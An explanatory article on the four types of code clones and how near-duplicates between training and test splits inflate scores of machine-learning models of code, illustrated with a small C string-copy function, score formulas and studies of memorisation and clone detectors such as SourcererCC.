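# Code clones and near-duplicates in machine-learning datasets of source code

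## What is a code clone, and what are the four types?

A code clone is a piece of source code that is identical or similar to another piece, under a stated definition of similarity. Programmers often create clones, mostly by copying and pasting, so clones end up in the datasets researchers use to train and test machine-learning models. Clones shared between the training and test data make test scores unreliable. Suppose a model has to judge whether a C function contains a security flaw, and its training data included the same function with two variables renamed. The model can answer correctly from memory, which raises its score without showing how well it would do on unfamiliar code.

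### Training, testing and scoring

Researchers usually divide a dataset into three parts. The model learns from the training set. Researchers use the validation set to make choices during development, such as when to stop training. They keep the test set aside until the end, then use the model's score on it to estimate how well the model will do on new code. This estimate is reliable only to the extent that the test items are new to the model.

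Many datasets of source code are function-level, meaning each entry is one function taken out of its file. A typical task on such data is vulnerability detection, in which a model classifies a function as vulnerable or not vulnerable. Five scores are commonly used to evaluate these models.

- Accuracy is the share of all functions that the model classifies correctly.
- Precision is the share of the functions flagged as vulnerable that really are vulnerable.
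- Recall is the share of the vulnerable functions that the model flags.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), and is high only if both are high.
- MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, takes in the right and wrong answers for both classes and runs from −1 to 1, where 0 is no better than chance.

Accuracy alone is misleading when one class is rare. If 50 of 1,000 functions are vulnerable, a program that labels them all safe has 95% accuracy and zero recall.

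### One function and four clones of it

Software engineers commonly sort clones into four types. The C function below serves as the original. It copies a name from `src` to `dst`, which has room for `size` characters. It stops at the end of the name, which C marks with the character `'\0'`, or when `dst` is full.

```c
int copy_name(char *dst, const char *src, int size)
{
    int i = 0;
    while (src[i] != '\0' && i < size - 1) {
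        dst[i] = src[i];
        i++;
    }
    dst[i] = '\0';
    return i;
}
```

The function has a small flaw. If `size` is 0, the loop never runs, but the line after it still writes one character to the destination, which has no room for it.

A Type-1 clone is identical code apart from whitespace, layout and comments.

```c
int copy_name(char *dst, const char *src, int size) {
    int i = 0;                      /* next free place */
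    while (src[i] != '\0' && i < size - 1) { dst[i] = src[i]; i++; }
    dst[i] = '\0';                  /* close the string */
    return i;
}
```

Here the braces have moved, the loop fits on one line and there are two comments. To a compiler it is the same function.

A Type-2 clone has an identical structure, with identifier names or literal values also changed. Identifiers are the names a programmer gives to variables and functions, and literals are values written directly in the code, such as `0` or `'\0'`.

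```c
int put_label(char *out, const char *in, int cap)
{
    int k = 0;
    while (in[k] != '\n' && k < cap - 1) {
        out[k] = in[k];
        k++;
    }
    out[k] = '\0';
    return k;
}
```

Every name has changed, as has one literal, which makes the loop stop at a newline character instead of the end of the string. The structure is still the same, symbol for symbol, but the loop can now run past the end of an input that contains no newline, a fault the original doesn't have. Svajlenko and Roy (2020) note more generally, in *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking*, that two Type-2 clones may have the same structure but different meanings.

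A Type-3 clone is similar code in which statements have also been added, changed or removed.

```c
int copy_name(char *dst, const char *src, int size)
{
    int i = 0;
    if (size < 1)
        return 0;
    while (src[i] != '\0' && i < size - 1) {
        dst[i] = src[i];
        i++;
    }
    dst[i] = '\0';
    return i;
}
```

The only change is the two-line check near the top, which fixes the flaw. In a vulnerability dataset, the original could therefore be labeled "vulnerable" and this clone "not vulnerable". The versions of a function before and after a small security fix will often be a pair like this.

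A Type-4 clone does the same thing but is written differently.

```c
int copy_name(char *dst, const char *src, int size)
{
    if (*src == '\0' || size <= 1) {
        *dst = '\0';
        return 0;
    }
    *dst = *src;
    return 1 + copy_name(dst + 1, src + 1, size - 1);
}
```

This version replaces the loop with recursion, copying one character and then calling itself to copy the rest. It leaves the same characters in memory as the original and returns the same number, and it has the same flaw when `size` is 0. Roy and Cordy (2007), in *A Survey on Software Clone Detection Research*, use a similar pair as their example, a factorial computed once by a loop and once by recursion. They add that two programmers who implement the same logic separately can produce a Type-4 clone without any copying.

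### Where the numbering comes from

The four types are older than the papers usually cited for them. In *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection*, Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2025) credit Carter and colleagues with first defining Type-3 and Type-4 in 1993. The University of Hertfordshire's archive lists a 1994 report by the same group, Carter, Frank and Tansley's *Clone detection in telecommunications software systems*, on a tool that used neural networks to find copied code in large telephone systems. Frank and Tansley also worked on a later, similar tool. *The Development of a Software Clone Detector*, a mid-1990s paper by Davey, Barson and colleagues, describes that tool and sets out all four types.

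Davey and colleagues number their clone types as we do today but define them differently. Their Type I clone is an exact copy, so a copy with different indentation, comments or names is Type II. Type III is a copy with small changes that "tailor it to some new function". Type IV is a functionally identical piece of code whose author possibly didn't know that a suitable function already existed. This last definition concerns how the code came to be written and doesn't require the two pieces to look different.

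Roy and Cordy list competing scales by Mayrand and colleagues (eight levels), Balazinska and colleagues (18 categories), and Kontogiannis (four types that don't quite match the modern ones).

The current definitions of the first three types go back to a 2002 comparison of clone detection tools. Researchers ran six tools on eight C and Java programs and needed a vocabulary that all the participants could accept. *Comparison and Evaluation of Clone Detection Tools*, published by Bellon, Koschke and colleagues in 2007, reported the results and defined three types by the text and syntax of the code. A Type 1 clone is an exact copy apart from whitespace and comments, a Type 2 clone is a syntactically identical copy with changed identifiers, and a Type 3 clone is a copy with changed, added or removed statements. The paper also described "semantic clones", which are alike in function, but left them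 out of the comparison because the tools looked for similar text.

In a technical report of September 2007, Roy and Cordy adopted those three types and added functional similarity as Type IV. Koschke (2007) had already listed "semantically equivalent segments" as a fourth type in *Software Clone Detection*, a set of slides for a talk that June. The four-type scheme did not become universal. *State of the Art Report on Clone Detection*, from the Irish software research centre Lero, compares three well-known reviews of the field and counts three types in one, four in another and nine in the third.

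### Where the definitions are loose

Suppose someone changes `int size` in the original function to `size_t size`, a type that can't hold negative numbers. When `size` is 0, `size - 1` now wraps round to a very large value, so the loop effectively has no limit. The function then copies the whole name into a destination with no room, whereas the original overflowed by only one character. Is the altered function still a Type-2 clone?

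Definitions of a Type-2 clone differ on whether data types may change. Bellon and colleagues, Roy and Cordy, and *Clones in Deep Learning Code* (2021) all allow changed types. Koschke's slides leave types out, and *Detecting Essence Code Clones via Information Theoretic Analysis* (2025) mentions only changed names. Svajlenko and Roy omit types from their formal definition but include them in their explanation of it. Definitions differ just as much on whether literal values may change.

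| Definition of Type-2 in | Changed names | Changed literals | Changed data types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellon and colleagues | yes | not listed | yes |
| Roy and Cordy | yes | yes | yes |
| Koschke | yes | yes | not listed |
| Svajlenko and Roy | yes | yes | only in the explanation |
| *Clones in Deep Learning Code* | yes | not listed | yes |
| *Detecting Essence Code Clones via Information Theoretic Analysis* | yes | not listed | not listed |

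Type-2 also includes clones whose variables are renamed inconsistently. Replacing `dst[i] = src[i]` with `out[k] = out[k]` still produces a Type-2 clone because the structure is unchanged, even though the new line copies each character onto itself. Bellon and colleagues call a clone parameterized if each old name corresponds to exactly one new name. They didn't separate these clones from the rest of Type-2, partly because a person would have had to check every pair for consistent renaming.

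The Type-3 definition has a bigger gap. It permits added, changed and removed statements without saying how many, so enough small edits could turn any function into any other and the two would still count as clones. Bellon and colleagues call the definition vague and mention that it could be tightened by limiting either the number of lines between two matching stretches of code or the Levenshtein distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. There was no consensus on either limit. In their experiment, Type-3 candidates were whatever the tools reported that wasn't Type-1 or Type-2, and a human analyst decided which were real clones.

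*Detecting Essence Code Clones via Information Theoretic Analysis* describes a later convention, from Svajlenko and colleagues, that divides the range into bands. They measure the similarity of two fragments by lines and by tokens, the smallest meaningful units of code, such as a name or a bracket. A pair is "strongly Type-3" from 0.7 up to 0.9, "moderately Type-3" from 0.5 up to 0.7, and "weakly Type-3/Type-4" below 0.5. The repaired `copy_name` shares ten of its twelve lines with the original, so its similarity by line count is 0.83, which makes it strongly Type-3. The bands make results comparable, but other cut-offs could have been chosen, and the lowest band does not separate Type-3 from Type-4.

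The border between Type-3 and Type-4 is hard to draw because Type-4 is defined by behaviour and the other types by text. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul point out that if Type-4 code has to look different, someone must specify how different, and that the usual definitions of Type-3 set no upper limit on changes. Roy and Cordy give an example of two fragments from the Unix program bison that differ only in their variable names and the order of their first two lines. The fragments count as Type-4 because they behave the same, but also as Type-3 because their text is nearly the same.

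Type-4 clones are hard to detect partly because Rice's theorem, a basic result in the theory of computation, implies that no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they compute the same thing. Someone must also decide what counts as the same behaviour. For example, the recursive `copy_name` gives the same results as the loop until a name is so long that the nested calls use up the available memory. Svajlenko and Roy ask whether bubble sort and merge sort, two different methods of putting a list in order, are clones because both sort, and they leave the question open.

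### People disagree too

Experts can disagree about whether two pieces of code are clones. *Subjectivity in Clone Judgment* (Kapser, Anderson and colleagues, 2007) describes a test at a workshop in Germany. Eight clone researchers each looked at 20 pairs of fragments that a detector had found in the database program PostgreSQL, and decided privately, by their own definitions, whether each pair was a clone. At least seven of the eight agreed on only half of the pairs. In the discussion afterwards, they found that they had all noticed the same features but weighed them differently. They listed "the code is idiomatic" both as a reason for calling a pair a clone and as a reason against. Another reason against was that the types in the code had changed.

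Twenty pairs is a small sample, and a forced yes or no exaggerates disagreement, but larger studies found similar disagreement. Bellon alone built the reference list for the 2002 experiment, accepting 4,319 clones after 77 hours of work. In *An Empirical Assessment of Bellon's Clone Benchmark*, Charpentier, Falleri and colleagues (2015) drew 1,080 of these clones at random and showed each one to two students, who had the definitions but didn't know that Bellon had approved the pairs. The researchers estimate that both students would accept only about half of Bellon's clones (48 to 54%) and that both would reject 10 to 14%.

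The same group, Charpentier, Falleri and colleagues, then studied people with long experience of Java in *Raters' Reliability in Clone Benchmarks Construction* (2017). Three outside raters and one of the project's own developers judged several hundred clones from two Java projects. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among the outside raters was −0.12 for one project and −0.05 for the other. One outside rater gave a different answer the second time on 11 of the 59 clones they judged twice.

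The definitions are more reliable than these figures suggest. Raters in the 2017 study had to judge whether a clone was useful for restructuring code or for keeping copies consistent, which depends on taste as well as similarity. The researchers excluded Type-1 clones because those are less open to dispute. They also cite an earlier study by Mende and colleagues, in which nine people compared whole functions with a concrete scenario in mind and agreed reasonably well. Function-level datasets contain whole functions, so a written criterion should help the people who check them more than finding better judges would. But a statement that a dataset "contains 20% clones" means little without the criterion used to identify them.

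### Pairs, clusters and near-duplicates

Two fragments that are clones of each other form a clone pair. For Type-1 and Type-2, if A is a clone of B and B is a clone of C, then A is a clone of C, so clones fall into groups in which every pair is a clone pair. Bellon and colleagues note that this doesn't hold for Type-3. If A is the ten-line original, B adds two lines to A, and C adds another two to B, then dividing the shared lines by all the lines in either version gives 10/12 = 0.83 for A and B, 12/14 = 0.86 for B and C, and 10/14 = 0.71 for A and C. With a threshold of 0.8, B is a clone of both A and C, but A and C aren't clones of each other.

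Roy and Cordy define a clone class as a maximal set of fragments in which every two form a clone pair. A clone cluster is a looser group of entries that a detector links together as copies. If A is similar enough to B to count as its clone, and B to C, but A and C are not similar enough to each other, then A and C cannot share a clone class. A detector that follows the chain from A to B to C will still put all three in one cluster. Cleaning the dataset by keeping only A then removes C as well, even though C is not a clone of A.

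A near-duplicate is code that a detector with a set threshold classifies as highly similar to another piece, though not necessarily identical. The four types describe how two pieces of code differ, while the label "near-duplicate" depends on the detector and its settings. For example, `copy_name` and `put_label` are Type-2 clones by definition, but a detector that compares the words in them will find little similarity because nearly every name has changed. A detector that replaces every name with the same placeholder before comparing them would match the two.

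### From maintenance to datasets

The people who devised these types were concerned with software maintenance. Bellon and colleagues explain that a programmer who finds an error in a piece of code must fix it in every copy, but usually nobody has recorded where the copies are. Davey and colleagues mention unofficial surveys suggesting that 25 to 30% of the modules in large, long-running projects may contain cloned code.

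Like clone researchers, someone who checks a dataset has to find undocumented copies in more code than a person can read. Clone researchers had already built tools for this, and Svajlenko and Roy counted at least 184 detection tools and techniques in the literature up to 2017. Researchers had also studied clones of whole functions, whose boundaries are clear. The first three clone types are defined only by the text of the code, so their definitions stay the same whether the goal is to fix bugs or to clean up a test set.

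However, some habits from maintenance work are poorly suited to machine-learning datasets. Clone studies commonly ignore short fragments. Bellon and colleagues set the minimum at six lines, and Roy and Cordy cite others who chose 15 or 50. Studies also discard clones that programmers can't do anything about. Roy and Cordy class four tiny Java functions, `isAbstract`, `isPublic`, `isStatic` and `isNative`, among the clones of no interest for maintenance. The functions differ only in their names and one constant. In a function-level dataset they would be four entries, and testing a model on one of them after training it on the other three would test very little.

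Labels also matter in a dataset, though not to a maintenance programmer, because they determine how a copy affects a model's score. The flawed `copy_name` and its repaired Type-3 clone are near-duplicates with opposite labels, so a model that has memorised one will misclassify the other in the test set if it repeats the label it learned.

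## How does a copy in the training data raise a test score?

A test score is a sound estimate of how a model will do on new code if the entries in the dataset are independent and identically distributed. "Identically distributed" means that the training and test entries come from the same source as the code the model will be used on. "Independent" means that each entry is a separate draw from that source, so the training set gives no information about any one test entry beyond what it shows about the source.

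Copies make the test set less independent of the training set. When a test function has a near-duplicate in the training set, the model has already seen almost the same input together with an answer. *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (Allamanis, 2018) analyzes how this affects models of source code. The analysis assumes that a tool will encounter no duplicates in use, which is reasonable for completing code as someone types, though not for every task.

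### Three places for a copy

The effect of a copy depends on where it ends up when researchers split the dataset. In-train duplicates are copies of each other within the training set, in-test duplicates are copies of each other within the test set, and a cross-set duplicate is a test entry with a copy in the training set. One clone cluster can produce all three. For example, a random split might put four of six copies of `copy_name` in the training set and two in the test set.

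In-train duplicates change what the model learns. Training adjusts a model to reduce its average error over the training set. A function with four copies in that set counts four times in the average, so fitting it reduces the average error more than fitting a function that occurs once.

Training on duplicates usually seems to make a model slightly worse. Allamanis trained code2vec, a model that proposes names for functions, with and without duplicates in its training data, then tested both versions on code free of duplicates. The F1 score was 44.7% with the duplicates and 46.0% without. JsNice, which proposes names for variables, was more accurate with the duplicates (34.4%) than without (29.4%), perhaps because removing them left it too little to learn from. These comparisons are rough because removing duplicates also shrinks the training set, and nobody can separate the two effects.

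Duplicates within the test set don't change the model, but they give some of its answers extra weight in the score. Duplicates shared between the training and test sets let the model answer from memory. According to *R+R* (2025), a similar distinction applies to vulnerability datasets, where copies within a subset can bias a model's performance, while copies across subsets can make the performance look better than it is.

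### The formula for copies inside the test set

Suppose a test set has N entries but only M distinct functions, because function i occurs cᵢ times. Let fᵢ be 1 if the model classifies function i correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and assume that it gives every copy the same answer. Accuracy is then the sum of cᵢfᵢ over the distinct functions, divided by N. Now split each count cᵢ into 1, for the first copy, and cᵢ − 1, for the surplus copies:

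Σcᵢfᵢ / N = Σfᵢ / N + Σ(cᵢ − 1)fᵢ / N

The first sum on the right has M terms, so that part equals M/N times the average over the distinct functions. The second sum covers the N − M surplus copies, so that part equals (N − M)/N times the average over those copies. The fraction (N − M)/N is the duplication factor, d: the share of entries that would go if someone kept only one from each clone cluster. This gives Allamanis's formula:

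measured score = (1 − d) × score over distinct functions + d × score over surplus copies

Suppose a test set of ten entries contains one function five times and five others once each. It has six distinct functions and four surplus copies, so d = 0.4. If the model classifies the repeated function and two of the others correctly, it scores 3/6 = 0.5 on the distinct functions. It also classifies all four surplus copies correctly, so the reported accuracy is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7.

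Duplicates within the test set can just as easily lower the reported score. If the model is wrong about the repeated function and right about three of the others, its accuracy on the six distinct functions is still 0.5, but the reported accuracy is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. In a large test set with many small clusters, such errors tend to cancel. Allamanis found that scores with the in-test duplicates were always very close to scores without them.

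The formula works for accuracy and for any other score that is an average over entries. Copies also shift F1 and MCC, but the formula doesn't give the size of the shift because these scores are not averages over entries.

Copies within the test set also make a score look more certain than it is. The usual standard error, which indicates how far a score may be off by chance, is calculated as if the ten entries were independent, but five of them are copies of one function. The test set is therefore worth about 3.3 unrepeated functions (10² divided by 5² + 1² + 1² + 1² + 1² + 1²), and the standard error should be about 1.7 times as large. A related problem arises when researchers put the same question to a language model several times and count every answer. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language models, cites work by Miller in which standard errors that allow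 for this repetition were sometimes more than three times the usual ones.

### Copies on both sides of the split

A test set in which every function occurs once has a d of 0, but its score may still be far too high if the training set contains copies of those functions. These cross-set duplicates raise the model's score on the copied functions without changing the weight of any answer.

Copies in the training data can raise the score of a program that has learned nothing about vulnerabilities. Such a program could store every training function with its label, then give each test function the label of a close match, or guess at random if there is none. On a test set of 1,000 functions, half of them vulnerable, it should get about 500 right if none has a copy in the training set. If 250 have a copy with the same label, it should get those 250 right plus about half of the other 750, for an accuracy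 of about 62.5%. Allamanis recommends running a simple matching program of this sort alongside the real models, since a suspiciously good result from it points to duplicates.

Real models mix memory with some general skill. Suppose a detector classifies 95% of the 250 copied functions correctly and 60% of the other 750. Its reported accuracy is 0.25 × 95% + 0.75 × 60% = 68.75%, but its accuracy on new functions is only 60%. In general, copies raise the score by their share of the test set times the difference in accuracy between copied and other functions, here 0.25 × 35 = 8.75 percentage points. *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (2026) concludes that widespread duplicates have the same effect on programs that look for passwords and keys left in source code, significantly inflating their scores.

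Memory may account for only part of the 8.75 points. Programmers copy some kinds of code more than others, and much of what they copy is routine, so the copied functions may have been easier to classify from the start. If the detector would have classified 75% of them correctly without seeing the copies, its accuracy on this test set would have been 63.75%, and memory would account for only 5 of the points.

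To tell whether a model scores higher on duplicated test items because it memorized them or because they are easier, researchers need to keep the test items the same and change the training data. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) did this with ordinary text in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*. They trained language models on C4, a large collection of web pages, and on two versions of it with duplicates removed. On validation texts that had no copy anywhere, their smaller models did about equally well whichever version they were trained on. On texts with a copy in the original training data, the model trained on the original did clearly better than the other two. All three models were tested on the same texts, so the advantage must have come from the training data, and its absence on the unique texts points to memorization.

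### How often a random split separates copies

A cross-set duplicate needs one copy in the test set and at least one in the training set. Random splits produce this constantly.

Suppose a share p of all entries goes to the training set, and consider one test entry from a cluster of size c. It has c − 1 other copies. Each of them misses the training set with probability 1 − p, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself c − 1 times. The test entry therefore has a copy in the training set with probability

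1 − (1 − p)^(c − 1)

When a share p = 0.8 of the entries goes to the training set, a common choice, the probability that a test entry has at least one copy there is 0.8 for a pair, 0.96 for a cluster of three and 0.998 for a cluster of five. These figures assume that copies are assigned independently, which is very nearly true in a large dataset. The probability rises with p, so for a pair it is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.9 at p = 0.9.

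The result also shows that d can understate the problem. If 2,000 of 10,000 functions form 1,000 pairs and the rest are unique, removing one function from each pair removes 1,000 entries, so d is 0.1. But 20% of the functions belong to a pair, so a random split with p = 0.8 leaves 16% of the test set with a copy in the training set. Allamanis calculated the expected share for ten datasets, with 60% of the entries in the training set, and it was higher than d in all ten. In Concode, a dataset of single Java methods, d was 68.7% and the expected share was 77.8%.

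In *Beyond the Diff*, Ouchebara and Dupont (2026) randomly split VulSpot, a recent dataset of C and C++ vulnerabilities, putting 80% of the functions in the training set. They counted two functions as near-duplicates if their Jaccard similarity, measured on runs of five tokens, was at least about 0.8. Of the vulnerable test functions, 57% had a near-duplicate in the training set, and for 50% that near-duplicate was the function's own repaired version. Since each repaired version had an 80% chance of being in the training set, roughly 62% of the vulnerable functions must have a repaired version that close to the original.

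These figures count the cases where a model could have used memory, and it may not have done so in all of them. A detector that links entries in chains may put two rather different functions in the same cluster, and a model may not have memorized a copy it saw in training.

### Larger models gain more from copies

How much a model remembers depends partly on its capacity, roughly the amount of detail it can store. Allamanis tested this with a small neural language model that predicts the next token in a JavaScript file from the tokens before it. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and longer vectors give it more capacity. Allamanis kept the design and the dataset fixed, lengthened the vectors, and measured accuracy on the test files with and without the cross-set duplicates. The gap between the two accuracies widened as the vectors grew, both for all tokens together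 and for identifiers alone.

The experiment varied one kind of capacity in one simple model, but it exposes a problem with comparing models. Suppose detector A correctly classifies 62% of new functions and 80% of copied ones, while detector B, which is larger, correctly classifies 60% and 95%. If a quarter of the test functions have copies in the training set, A scores 66.5% and B scores 68.75%, even though B is worse on new functions. Because the copies change the ranking, researchers can't fix the comparison by subtracting the same number of points from every score. Lee and colleagues point out that overlap also favors settings that make a model overfit, that is, fit its training data too closely. This can happen during development if the validation set contains copies and researchers choose the settings that score best on it.

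Later experiments confirm the effect of size in much larger models and show that repetition also matters. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) planted questions from seven text benchmarks in training data and trained language models on it from scratch. They left out 10,000 questions for comparison. Every group of questions had the same mix of benchmarks, so the groups should have been about equally hard. With four copies of each planted question, a model with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored 5 percentage points higher on the planted questions than on those left out. For a model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on the same amount of text, the difference was 20 points. For a model of intermediate size, the difference grew from 11 points with four copies to 25 with 12 copies, 44 with 32 and 51 with 144.

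Those questions were in English. In *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025) measured recall of code more directly. They fine-tuned StarCoder2, a family of code models, which means they trained the existing models further on a smaller dataset, here 20,000 Java files. They gave a model 100 tokens from one of the files and checked whether it produced the next 50 exactly. The table gives the share of passages that the smallest and largest models completed exactly, before and after fine-tuning, by how many times the passage occurred in the files.

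| Occurrences | 3 billion parameters, before | 3 billion, after | 15 billion parameters, before | 15 billion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 4.9% | 2.3% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 6.5% | 23.7% | 7.5% | 35.2% |
| 3 | 12.2% | 45.1% | 12.7% | 54.4% |
| More than 3 | 26.3% | 63.1% | 30.0% | 60.9% |

A single extra copy had a large effect on the smaller model, which gained 2.5 percentage points on passages that occurred once and about 17 on passages that occurred twice. The "before" columns show that passages with many copies were easier to complete even before the models had trained on these files. This supports the earlier caution against treating every correct answer on copied code as memorized.

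Salerno and colleagues conclude that smaller models are more prone to memorising the data used for fine-tuning, which seems to contradict the other experiments. Their figures support this only for passages that occurred more than three times, where the smaller model gained 37 points and the larger one 31. The larger model gained more for passages that occurred one, two or three times. Most clusters in ordinary datasets are small, so passages with more than three occurrences are less typical.

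Catal, Rani and Gall (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, fine-tuned six code models and found that memorisation rose with model size and was strongest for frequent, simple snippets. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, found that the OLMo-3 model with 32 billion parameters reproduced the logic of training functions in different wording 20 to 70% more often than the version with 7 billion. The Python functions that the larger model reproduced almost word for word had an average of 4.8 near-duplicates each in the training data, compared with 0.2 for functions it did not reproduce.

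Exact recall directly raises a model's score on a code completion test. In vulnerability detection, the model only has to recall a label, which contains far less information than 50 tokens of code, so it might well have memorized the right label for a function it couldn't reproduce.

### When copies leave a score alone or lower it

A copy in the training data can't raise a test score much if the model would have been right without it. Allamanis found that duplicates raised scores most for identifiers, which are hard to predict, and expects a much smaller effect on other tokens, such as brackets and keywords. Sometimes duplicates have almost no effect. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023) removed the cross-set duplicates from Big-Vul, a dataset of C and C++ functions, and reports practically the same MCC as before.

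The advantage from copies can also fade with longer training. Bordt and colleagues planted questions 12 times each in the training data of their smallest model and found an 18-point advantage after a short training run, but no detectable advantage after a run 7.5 times as long. *Hubble* (2025) likewise found that models trained on more data memorised planted texts less, although larger models needed fewer copies to memorise a text.

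Further training on a different task can also weaken a model's memory of test items. *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment in which a model was first trained on data that included some of the later test items, then had all of its parameters fine-tuned for each of four tasks. The model had a statistically significant advantage on those items in only two of the four. Recalling code also doesn't guarantee that it works. In *E2E-SWE* (2026), models had to build whole programs that already exist in public. On 24 to 30 of the 186 tasks, over half of the short token sequences written by Claude Fable 5 and two other strong models matched the original code, but this was far from enough to ensure a solution.

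Copies with opposite labels can lower a score. In the example of the detector that classifies 60% of new functions correctly, the 250 copied functions in the test set could be vulnerable while their copies in the training set are the repaired versions. If the detector tends to repeat the labels of the training copies, it might get only 30% of the 250 right, which would reduce its accuracy to 52.5%. Under a random split of VulSpot, half of the vulnerable test functions had repaired versions in the training set. Ouchebara and Dupont count such pairs among the leaks that inflate results, but the pairs could help only a detector that can detect what the repair changed.

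Identical code with conflicting labels lowers the score, because a model that gives identical inputs the same answer must get some of them wrong. Juliet, a collection of artificial test programs, contains helper functions that appear under both labels. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* reports that a detector's MCC on Juliet rose from 0.910 to 0.987 when the researchers removed the conflicting entries from the test set alone. In D2A, a dataset labeled by an automatic code checker, conflicts were so common that the detector found no vulnerable functions and its MCC was 0. Its MCC reached 0.748 after the researchers removed the conflicts from both the training and test sets, but 0.748 was still too high because D2A also contains many copies whose labels agree.

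## How are clone detectors adapted to single functions?

The number of near-duplicates found in a dataset depends on the detector used. One widely reused detector was first built to compare functions. Allamanis rebuilt it for whole files, and other researchers then ran the rebuilt version on functions. Settings that suit a file with hundreds of tokens can work badly on a function with twenty.

### SourcererCC and bags of tokens

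*SourcererCC* (Sajnani, Saini and colleagues, 2015) presented a detector that can search hundreds of millions of lines of code on one ordinary computer. The detector treats each function as a bag of tokens, which is a list of the function's keywords, identifiers and literals with the number of times each occurs. The bag leaves out operators, such as `<` and `+`, and ignores token order.

Two functions A and B count as clones if they share enough tokens relative to the larger of the two:

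shared tokens ≥ θ × (number of tokens in the larger function)

The researchers set the threshold θ to 0.7 in their tests, so a function with 40 tokens and one with 50 had to share at least 35 to count as clones. Swapping two statements leaves the bag of tokens unchanged, and adding a line changes it only a little, so the method can find Type-3 clones. It compares names exactly as written, so it finds a Type-2 clone only if enough of the names stay the same.

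Comparing every pair of functions would take too long, since n functions form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or about 11 trillion for 4.7 million functions. To avoid this, SourcererCC sorts the tokens in each bag from the rarest in the collection to the most common. Suppose two bags of five tokens must share four to count as clones. Each can contain at most one token that the other lacks, so at least one token must be among the first two in both bags. An index of these first tokens is enough to find every possible clone of a function, and the list of candidates is short because rare tokens occur in few functions. The program also stops a comparison as soon as the remaining tokens can't bring the pair up to the threshold.

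With these shortcuts, SourcererCC searched 250 million lines of Java in four and a half days. Of the 4.7 million functions longer than ten lines, 2.4 million (51%) had at least one clone.

### Allamanis's version for files

Allamanis wanted to find copied files and could therefore simplify the method. The resulting algorithm has five steps.

1. Split each file into tokens and keep only the identifiers and literals. This drops keywords as well as operators.
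2. Skip any file with fewer than 20 of these tokens.
3. Build a set, which lists each remaining token once, and a multiset, which also records how often it occurs.
4. Compare every pair of files, and link two files if the Jaccard similarity is above 0.8 for their sets and above 0.7 for their multisets.
5. Treat similarity as transitive, so that every chain of linked files becomes one clone cluster.

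For multisets, the Jaccard similarity takes the smaller of the two counts for each token, adds these up, and divides by the sum of the larger counts. It therefore reflects how often two files use each token, whereas the set comparison only measures whether they use the same tokens.

Allamanis based the thresholds on SourcererCC's defaults and trials on a C# dataset, and found that the results didn't depend much on the exact values. But a Jaccard threshold of 0.7 is stricter than SourcererCC's threshold of 0.7. If two bags of 100 tokens share 80, SourcererCC's measure is 80/100 = 0.8, while the Jaccard similarity is 80/120 = 0.67. Two bags of equal size must share about 82% of their tokens to reach a Jaccard similarity of 0.7.

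The simplified tool compares all pairs directly, which took five hours for 112,000 JavaScript files on a machine with 16 processor cores. Allamanis also ran it on four datasets of single functions by treating each function as a file, and kept the 20-token minimum.

### Back to functions

*Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* applied this tool to four vulnerability datasets. It lowered the minimum from 20 tokens to five because functions are shorter than files. It used Type-3 similarity as the criterion, on the grounds that even loosely similar functions repeat patterns and tokens that can affect a model's training and its score. It counted two entries as clones only if they had the same label. Under these rules, the uniqueness of the datasets ranged from 0.021 to 0.899.

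The same-label rule exists because a typical security fix changes only a few lines. A detector that ignored labels would often treat a flawed function and its repaired version as copies, and cleaning the data would then remove one of them, even though a model has to tell them apart. Many functions could be lost this way. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PrimeVul, a dataset with 6,968 vulnerable C and C++ functions. For 5,480 of these (79%), the dataset also contains a repaired version that shares at least 80% of the text.

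However, the rule depends on accurate labels. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* also reports that a manual check of vulnerable entries in three datasets of real code found 20 to 71% of the labels to be wrong. If a repaired function is wrongly labeled "vulnerable", the rule counts it as a copy of the flawed one. The rule also leaves near-duplicates with opposite labels in the dataset, where they can still mislead a model after a random split.

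### What the rules do to a short function

The function `copy_name` from the first section contains 21 identifiers and literals, but only eight distinct ones: `copy_name`, `dst`, `src`, `size`, `i`, `0`, `1` and `'\0'`. The table compares the function with altered versions. The figures include the function's first line, and the last column adds the eight keywords that SourcererCC also counts.

| Altered version | Set similarity (must exceed 0.8) | Multiset similarity (must exceed 0.7) | Linked by Allamanis's rule | SourcererCC's overlap (at least 0.7) |
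|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1: new layout and comments | 8/8 = 1 | 21/21 = 1 | yes | 29/29 = 1 |
| Type-2: only the function's name changed | 7/9 = 0.78 | 20/22 = 0.91 | no | 28/29 = 0.97 |
| Type-2: every name changed (`put_label`) | 3/14 = 0.21 | 3/39 = 0.08 | no | 11/29 = 0.38 |
| `<` changed to `<=` | 8/8 = 1 | 21/21 = 1 | yes | 29/29 = 1 |
| Type-3: repaired with an added check | 8/8 = 1 | 21/24 = 0.88 | yes | 29/34 = 0.85 |
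| Type-4: recursive version | 7/8 = 0.88 | 13/29 = 0.45 | no | 19/29 = 0.66 |

Allamanis's rule misses a copy of a function with eight distinct tokens if only the function's name is changed. The two versions share seven distinct tokens and have nine between them, so their set similarity is 7/9 = 0.78, below the threshold of 0.8. In general, renaming k of n distinct tokens leaves a set similarity of (n − k)/(n + k). A file with 100 distinct tokens can have eleven of them renamed and still meet the threshold.

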